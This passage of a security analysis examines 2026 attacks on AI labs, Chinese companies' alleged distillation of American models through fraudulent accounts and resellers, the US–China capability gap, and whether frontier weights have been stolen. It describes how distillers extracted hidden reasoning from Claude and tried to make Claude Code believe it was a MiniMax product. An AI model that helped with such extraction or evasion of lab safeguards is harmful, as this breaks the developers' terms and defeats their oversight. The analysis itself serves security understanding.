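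Ladish and Heim, however, expected state attackers to choose a vendor in order to reach a particular valuable target. The attackers of 2026 poisoned popular free software and took whatever they could from thousands of victims, including the labs. The LessWrong commenter who wanted labs to write their own software came closer to describing this weakness. Nearly every software company relies on free libraries, so the success of prediction 4 is only weak evidence about AI labs in particular.

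The failures also took few resources to exploit. Anyone who looked could have found the two March leaks. The Discord group needed a colleague's login and a good guess, and Ram Varadarajan, who runs a company that sells security technology, told SiliconANGLE that the breach "didn't require a sophisticated attack". Poisoning a library takes skill, but one successful attempt can reach thousands of companies, so it takes very few resources per victim. None of these incidents resembled Pegasus or the billion-dollar operation that Wiblin and Karnofsky had discussed.

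Companies guard their most valuable files more closely than draft blog posts or a contractor's login, and none of the spring's attackers is known to have got near the labs' weights, so these failures don't show that the weights are equally easy to take. But a state can use easy methods too, and Karnofsky's argument about the risks of hard operations applies much less to them. Poisoning a software library or using a borrowed login takes little effort and is hard to trace to a government, so a state that wanted a lab's secrets would have good reason to start with such methods.

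## Distillation: copying abilities without breaking in

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, without breaking into the developer's systems. It pays for access to the model, asks it a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Since early 2025, American labs and officials have accused Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale and against the labs' rules.

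### How distillation works

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then picking one. In the method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. If the teacher gives one word 70 per cent and another 25 per cent, the student learns from both numbers. A paying customer usually sees only the word the teacher picked. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, pointed out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that customers therefore can't use the original method. They train on the teacher's text instead.

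A developer starts by collecting prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming. In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert wrote that these sets have contained around a million prompts, and that collecting them is now often the hardest part.

Next, the developer sends the prompts to the stronger model. The most useful answers include the model's reasoning, because the student can then learn the steps as well as the result. Many American labs therefore hide the reasoning, but customers have found ways around that. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), customers have prompted its model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes another trick, in which the customer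 submits a chain of reasoning and asks the model to criticise and improve it.

The developer then removes duplicate, incorrect and weak answers. Finally, it trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Lambert thinks this is why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude.

A developer can also have the stronger model grade the student model's attempts at a task, then train the student on those grades. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that this matters most for work that is hard to check, such as translating a large program into another programming language. Lambert doubts that it helps much, because such grades are unreliable and the best models cost too much to use this way.

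### What carries over and what doesn't

The clearest public measurements come from distillation done openly. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used its reasoning model R1 to teach several smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on two mathematics tests, MATH and the harder AIME, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

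| Model | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored close to its teacher. Even the smallest did well on the easier mathematics, but the small students fell far behind on the harder tests. These scores include abilities the Qwen models already had before DeepSeek trained them, so they overstate what distillation added. Still, Epoch AI estimates that the training needed only about 4 billion tokens, which is very little for a language model.

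Distillation seems to work best for a well-defined skill that the student's developer has not yet worked on much. Lambert's example is research-level physics, where an initial set of answers from a leading model would give a rival a useful start. Distillation works less well for factual knowledge. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on questions that require a lot of recall.

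Skills that depend on reinforcement learning are also hard to copy. A model trained this way learns from its own successes and failures at solving problems, so another model's answers can't replace its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, which the student model's developer has to pay for. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as labs rely more on reinforcement learning.

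The results are also hard to predict. Lambert reported that answers from some teachers make a student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model than expected. A developer therefore has to experiment to find which answers help.

Safeguards may not carry over at all. A student model that learns to write hacking tools from a stronger model's code does not automatically learn when to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum has an interest in stressing this danger because its members sell the models that rivals copy. The mechanism is still plausible, since people collecting programming answers have little reason to collect refusals too.

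### How a distilled copy differs from a stolen one

Distilling a model gives the copier an imperfect version of the skills they asked about, whereas stealing its weights gives the thief everything the model can do, including abilities the thief didn't know about.

The thief also skips training, while the distiller needs a good model to start from, chips to train it on and people who know how to do it. The answers can be cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 160 billion tokens would cost $2.4 million. Distillation lets a company short of chips benefit from computing done on someone else's. Lambert called it "a shortcut to more compute" and thought getting access to a banned model was much easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of chips.

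Stolen weights keep working even if the lab discovers the theft and changes every password. A distilled model also keeps the abilities it has learned, but its developer needs access again to copy a better model when the lab releases one. Each attempt gives the lab another chance to notice, because the prompts have to go through the lab or a cloud company running its model.

### The accusations

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and startled the industry because it came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower reported cost. That month OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI claims DeepSeek used its model to train cheaper alternative*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed large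 amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek. It also noted that OpenAI had not provided proof.

OpenAI gave more detail on 12 February 2026 in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had hidden where the requests came from by sending them through other companies' routing services.

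Anthropic published the most specific report eleven days later. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with other customers' ordinary requests.

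Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses, account data and other technical traces. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

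CNAS describes a mature market in such access. The resellers, known as transfer stations, route requests through rented servers, often in Hong Kong or Singapore. The top seller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions, and another reseller lists banned accounts among its normal expenses. CNAS also thought the three companies' similar methods might point to coordination, though a simpler explanation is that they bought from the same kind of reseller.

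In April 2026, the White House accused mostly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" distillation. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

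The agencies' details deserve some caution. They listed a dozen American models that DeepSeek had allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

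Lambert also disagrees with the agencies about Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship model of 2026. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train the model. Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have much effect. The agencies may know things he doesn't, but they did not publish the evidence that would settle the question.

### How much data the accounts could have collected

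Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that in a few weeks, so volume alone would not have exposed an average account. Some accounts must have been much busier. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and said the company had used hundreds of accounts, which means an average of at least 3,400 per account.

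The size of the resulting training set depends on the length of the exchanges, which Anthropic did not disclose. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which would total 160 billion to 400 billion tokens. Exchanges that long are plausible for programming tasks but not for ordinary chat. At 1,000 tokens each, the total would be 16 billion.

The three companies' shares also differ enormously.

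| Company | Exchanges | Tokens, if each exchange has 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. He judged that the three companies' combined tokens could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, but that DeepSeek's share would have a negligible effect. CNAS wrote that the tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's whole fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". CNAS put that set at 6.4 billion tokens. Even at 25,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's share would have been smaller than that, so the claim is wrong for DeepSeek.

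All these totals are probably higher than the amount of usable training data, since developers discard many answers and use some exchanges only for marking. But the companies probably took more from American labs overall, because Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own model.

### The case for the defence

China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless. Its spokesperson said that distillation was a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, also objected that the agencies had given no evidence. The foreign ministry urged the United States to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious'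 AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and OpenAI has sold tools that let customers train its smaller models on answers from its larger ones. Developers also use distillation on their own models. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V4 by training separate specialist models and then distilling them into one, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). A Chinese company's statement that it used distillation is therefore no evidence that it copied an American model.

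American companies also train models on text from Chinese ones. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model. Moonshot had released Kimi's weights and allowed this use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers.

Breaking that rule is a breach of contract, but distillation is not in itself a crime. Whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets is an open legal question, according to Just Security. Prosecutors would have a stronger case over how the companies gained access. CNAS suggests that using fraudulent credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access. Even so, a US court would have trouble reaching defendants in China.

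The defence is also right that the public evidence consists mostly of the accusers' statements. Anthropic competes with these companies and used its announcement to argue for limits on selling chips to China. It did not publish the account records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The agencies did not explain where their information came from, but some of it probably came from the labs. For instance, they wrote that MiniMax had tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product, which Anthropic was well placed to see.

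Outsiders have tried to detect distillation by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI noted that such comparisons might suggest DeepSeek had switched from distilling OpenAI's models to distilling Google's. It was unsure how much weight to give this evidence, partly because it had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

Large-scale distillation by at least some of these companies is very likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each reported it, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that the companies could have rebutted it point by point. Anthropic also had to admit that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks. How much distillation contributed to China's progress is much less certain. CNAS argued that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for these companies to go to such trouble for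 nothing. But if the answers cost only a few million dollars, even a small improvement would justify buying them.

### Why guarding the weights doesn't stop it

The warnings of 2022 and 2023 concentrated on intruders, deceived or disloyal staff, and suppliers. Ladish and Heim, DasSarma, and Karnofsky did not focus on ordinary paid access to models. DasSarma mentioned paid access to GPT-3, but only as a sign of growing secrecy.

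Other people were already discussing this kind of copying. Lambert recalled that the labs' terms had long barred customers from training competing models, and that American academics and builders of open models worried about the rule in those years. The security writers' lack of attention to copying is partly understandable, because the models of 2022 had fewer abilities worth copying. Lambert thought copying Claude's ability to carry out long tasks had become much more valuable than copying earlier versions of Claude.

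Weight security alone would not have prevented distillation. Even if a lab reached SL5, the top of RAND's scale, any customer who asked enough questions could still copy its model's abilities. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because the lab sells its model's answers and has to send them out, even when they add up to a lot of data. At about four bytes per token, 160 billion tokens come to about 640 gigabytes of text, roughly a third of the size of a model with a trillion weights.

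Labs can look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of accounts sending near-identical prompts about one skill. Resellers can hide a customer's name, location and habits, but the prompts still have to reach the model. However, any one company may see too few of them to notice a pattern, because a distiller can spread requests over several services, and cloud companies that run a lab's model for their own customers may have promised not to share those customers' prompts with the lab. The three agencies recommended subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful but would also give worse answers to any customer the lab wrongly suspected.

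The surest defence is for a lab to offer its best model only through its own products or to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos for other reasons. Lambert doubted that any leading lab would stop letting other companies build on its models, because that business is too important.

Distillation does not support prediction 5, that theft would help rivals catch up, because the distillers did not take weights or secret files. It counts slightly against the prediction as worded, since a rival that can buy useful answers has less need to steal. The broader fear looks better founded, because a less careful developer can benefit from a leading lab's work without the lab's consent. Someone who regards the fraudulent accounts as a form of theft could reasonably call prediction 5 partly correct, although the warners did not emphasise this route.

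The accusations also provide little evidence for prediction 2, that states would increasingly target labs. The agencies claimed only that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing, which does not show that the government ordered it.

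## How much of China's catch-up came from its own work

Without stealing a lab's secrets, a Chinese company could catch up by buying answers from American models, doing its own research, reading papers, hiring well or getting better chips. The more of China's progress these routes explain, the less that progress supports prediction 5, that theft would help rivals catch up.

### How far behind Chinese models are

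Researchers measure the gap in months by asking how long ago an American model could do what the best Chinese model can do now. Epoch AI did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and found when the leading American model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. By this measure, Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

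The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. In December 2025 the gap was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, got a similar result with a different method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). It used a technique from school exams that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two scores, and is 50 per cent when they are equal. CAISI estimated these scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as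 high.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The estimates differ because they rely on different tests. V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and nearly matched it on GPQA, a set of science questions. But on a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on public tests, even by accident, so the private ones deserve more weight. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, although it is part of a government with a stake in the answer.

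The disagreement came up again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a public ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that China had caught up.

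K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had completed 16 steps of UK AISI's 32-step attack. If the conditions were comparable, K3 was about five months behind on this test. That fits UK AISI's earlier estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, that open-weight models are four to seven months behind.

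By December, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked Chinese model on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It ranked twelfth with a score of 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to 祁 (2026), *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a Chinese commentary on why American models lead again. A Kimi model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis switched to harder and less public tests in October. On another index, K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an earlier American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

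| Date | Gap | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) | Epoch AI | Index of many benchmarks |
| December 2025 | About 8 months | Calculated from Epoch AI | Same index |
| April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI | 16 benchmarks, some private |
| April 2026 | About 2 months | DeepSeek's results, according to CAISI | Benchmarks DeepSeek chose |
| July 2026 | A couple of weeks | Flanders-China | General rankings |
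| July 2026 | About 5 months | Calculated from UK AISI and CAISI | One simulated attack |
| December 2026 | About 3 months | EconoTimes | A separate progress index |

Peer-reviewed figures are scarcer and older. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites estimates from 2024 and 2025 that open-weight models trail by 6 to 12 months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the category also includes American ones. Epoch AI has published lower figures for open-weight models, with an average of three months in one estimate and four months for early 2026.

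Release dates add noise to these comparisons too. K3 came out soon after Fable 5, so it looked only weeks behind on any test where the two were close. Rankings of publicly available models also leave out restricted ones such as Mythos Preview.

On the broad tests, which are the most reliable, Chinese labs cut the gap roughly in half after the spring of 2024 and then stayed perhaps five to eight months behind. They have not overtaken the leaders on any broad measure here, but even keeping pace was difficult because the American labs were improving quickly and had far more computing power. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

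### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek's papers make the origins of its methods easier to trace than those of most labs' methods. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 describes a model with 671 billion weights that uses only 37 billion for each token. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. Google researchers had published the basic design years earlier, and DeepSeek refined it by using many more, smaller experts.

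V3 also saves memory. A model writing a long text has to keep a record of every earlier token, which can fill a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed record and reconstructs what the model needs. DeepSeek introduced the method with V2 in May 2024 and reported that it shrank the record by 93 per cent compared with the company's previous model.

R1, released in January 2025, added reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave the model problems with answers a computer could check, and had it write a group of answers to each. A method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then scored every answer against the rest of its group:

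score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the high-scoring answers more likely. GRPO uses the group's average where the usual method needed a second large model to estimate how well the first should do.

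In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this to V3's base model without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand worked examples.

Outsiders reproduced a good part of DeepSeek's work. Within days of its paper, a group at Berkeley used the same approach to train small models to solve a number puzzle for about $30. A harder test came in March 2025, when researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published a system called DAPO. Their first attempt, using plain GRPO, DeepSeek's training algorithm, scored 30 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for a model of the same size. After several fixes, the researchers reached 50 per cent. DeepSeek's paper had therefore left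 out important details, but a competent team could fill them in within two months.

Nobody has publicly repeated V3's whole training run, which would cost millions of dollars and require data that DeepSeek did not release. But the weights are public, so anyone can check the design and test what the model can do.

### What the headline cost leaves out

DeepSeek's much-publicised figure of $5.6 million for training V3 is based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

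The reported number of chip-hours is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per active weight per token. V3 has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in the reported time, each chip would have needed to run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a large training run. Much of the arithmetic in V3's training used 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes even faster.

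But the $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run. DeepSeek's report excluded earlier research and experiments from that figure. It also omits salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips.

Experiments usually take up most of a lab's computing. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research spending at three companies, including MiniMax and Z.ai. A lab that could copy the leaders' methods should need fewer experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share was larger but Z.ai's was not, so this comparison gives no clear sign of copying.

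R1 was still efficient. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, the first of the new reasoning models. But Epoch AI also thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

### Where the progress came from

Some of DeepSeek's efficiency clearly came from original research. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it can't have taken the method from o1. A shortage of chips also gives a lab reason to try risky ideas that might save computing power. But Epoch AI doubts that labs with few chips innovate faster overall. Testing ideas takes computing power, richer labs can pay more for talent, and OpenAI and Google developed most of the big advances, including reasoning models.

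Chinese labs got much of the rest from *published work*. Even a product announcement can help, because a rival that knows something is possible will put more effort into it. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning and that more thinking time improved the answers. Several labs followed within months. Epoch AI compares this with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information. The leading labs also learn from Chinese papers.

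Open-weight models spread progress within China. Chinese researchers told the newsletter AI Proem (*The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*) that DeepSeek supplied a near-frontier base model and other companies closed the remaining gap with later training. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, used an architecture very close to that of DeepSeek's V3. A company that does this is borrowing, but from another Chinese company that chose to share. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were also building products on Chinese open models.

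Hiring from American labs seems to explain less of the catch-up, at least at DeepSeek. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of 201 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Lower pay also makes it harder to recruit from America. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Still, one person who returns with the right knowledge could matter a great deal, and these figures wouldn't show it.

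*Chips* matter more than any of these, according to Epoch AI, because computing power does the most to determine which companies can compete at the frontier. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market and could legally sell there until October 2023. Smuggling is also well documented. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a case about a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Those chips could account for a good deal of progress, but the public evidence rarely connects them to a particular model. Smuggling breaks export law but takes nothing from an AI lab, so it doesn't support prediction 5 either.

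### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review, published in November 2026, of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. An anonymous American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two anonymous people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official's government wants China to restrain its companies, and people close to the developers have reason to credit the developers' own work.

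The documents show that distillation is widespread but give little evidence of how much it helped. For example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. Chinese government documents encourage distillation but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

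Epoch AI has made the best attempt to estimate how much distillation helps. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a lab needs severalfold. That would make distillation the most convincing single explanation for how labs with few chips keep up, though it probably wouldn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

A Chinese lab doesn't have to make up all of that disadvantage, because it is only matching what the leaders could do some months ago. RAND reported that better algorithms were halving the necessary computing every eight months. At that rate, a seven-month delay reduces the computing needed by a factor of about 1.8, which shrinks a tenfold disadvantage to between five- and sixfold. If distillation saves a factor of three, a factor of nearly two is left for other causes to explain. The leaders also had less computing power seven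 months earlier, which would shrink the remainder further. On these rough numbers, the official's claim does not look absurd.

But the calculation assumes that the Chinese lab already knows the algorithms the leaders have developed since, and distillation doesn't supply those. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distilled data mostly as a way to get a model started before reinforcement learning makes the larger gains. Its writer works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils. Lambert writes in Interconnects that most distillation is fairly mundane and consists of using a strong model to clean up and refine data a developer already has.

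DeepSeek has denied deliberately training V3's base model on answers from OpenAI's models. In the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, the company acknowledged that the base model's web data contained many such answers and that the model could have learned from them indirectly. Outsiders can't check the denial without the training data. Even if the denial is false, R1-Zero's gains came largely from a training method that other teams have since used successfully.

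The two people in the Reuters report are therefore probably closer to the truth. Distillation was an important factor, and perhaps the largest for some companies and skills, but the public evidence does not show that it was the "main reason". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, likewise reported that analysts did not regard distillation as the only explanation.

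A better test may come soon, because American labs are making distillation harder. If Chinese models fall further behind while their supply of chips stays the same, the official's view will look stronger. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months, and mentions both export controls and a crackdown on distillation. But the result will be hard to interpret, because leading labs now also use their own models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap by itself.

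### Theft against open research

The remaining explanation is espionage. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) group it with researchers who return home among the American sources of Chinese ability, but single out distillation for particular attention. Thieves have taken secrets from American labs, including the documents Ding copied from Google, but no public evidence connects those or any other stolen files to an advance in a Chinese model.

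In 2022 a commenter on LessWrong predicted that espionage would account for little of the research that spreads between labs. So far that prediction has been more accurate than prediction 5. The main ideas behind V3 and R1 came from published work or from DeepSeek's own earlier papers, and other teams got similar results from the published methods. DeepSeek's R1 paper also describes two approaches that failed. One graded each step of the model's reasoning, and the other searched through possible answers much as a chess program searches through moves. A lab that had OpenAI's unpublished method would have had less reason to spend time on either.

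This evidence can rule out theft as the main cause more easily than as a minor one. Stolen weights might be detectable, because a copied model's parameters would match the original's. A stolen insight would leave no such match. If a Chinese lab learned from a leaked document that a certain method works, it would still run its own experiments, write its own code and perhaps publish the result as its own discovery, and outsiders would attribute the gain to good engineering. The rough calculation above would include the method among the algorithms the lab is assumed to know already.

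The measurements are also too coarse to reveal a theft that saved a lab six weeks, because estimates for the same model in the same month differ by half a year. The victim might also keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023.

DeepSeek also built R1 when more of the relevant research was public. The leading American labs now publish much less about how they train their models, so espionage could matter more to the models of 2026 than it did to R1, though there is no public evidence that it does.

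Prediction 5 looks wrong if it means that theft was the main cause of China's catch-up, but public evidence is not enough to test whether theft gave some help.

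## Whether any frontier weights are known to have been stolen

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed any theft of weights from a closed frontier model (one whose developer doesn't let others download it). Prediction 7 was that thieves would take weights if protection did not improve, so its accuracy depends on whether such a theft has happened.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft" as of December 2025. Four searches covering the year since then (two of the web, one of news and one of research papers) also found no confirmed theft. They could have missed an obscure case, but are unlikely to have missed a confirmed theft from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

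Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), came close to the same conclusion in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She divided a lab's secrets into models, algorithms, training data and hardware, and said thieves had already taken some from top companies. Her examples were the 2023 OpenAI breach, Ding's theft from Google and the Mercor breach. These cover algorithms, hardware and data, but she gave no example of a stolen model. Toner sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, so she may know more than most outsiders, though former directors usually can't discuss everything they learned.

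Claims that frontier weights have been stolen, such as Ladish's in 2024, are guesses. The American accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 concerned distillation rather than stolen weights.

### The nearest cases

The closest thing to a confirmed theft happened in October 2022 at NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime pictures. Days after it launched its image generator, an intruder got into its code repositories. The company confirmed the breach, and its files, including the image model's weights, soon circulated on file-sharing networks.

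This was a theft of closed weights, months after DasSarma had been unable to think of one. But the model was far from the frontier. NovelAI had built it by retraining Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could already download. Read literally, the *International AI Safety Report* is wrong that there are no documented thefts, but its statement holds for the leading models it was discussing.

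The leak of Meta's LLaMA is a weaker case of theft because it didn't require a break-in. In February 2023 Meta began sending the weights to outside researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a copy online.

The third case is the model "Miqu", which an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face in January 2024. Users suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. Mistral had built that model on Meta's Llama 2, so it was not a frontier model either. The customer had the weights legitimately, but the case shows that a lab can lose control of weights through a customer's staff.

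All three cases became public because someone posted the files, which let other people run them and check that they were real. An offer of stolen frontier weights on a criminal forum would count as evidence only if the files could be checked in the same way. A spy who wanted to keep a theft secret would not post the files, so the known cases are mostly evidence about people who wanted to share them.

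### What a thief could do with the weights

Stealing weights saves the cost of training. In an August 2024 interview, Sella Nevo, whose team at RAND wrote *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding salaries and infrastructure (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said running a model usually cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

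Selling access to a stolen model would probably be a bad business. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. He also thinks a thief would learn little about how a lab does its research from the weights, which show a model's design but not the methods and failed experiments behind it. An exception would be a model trained on the lab's internal documents, because the thief could then prompt it for information from them.

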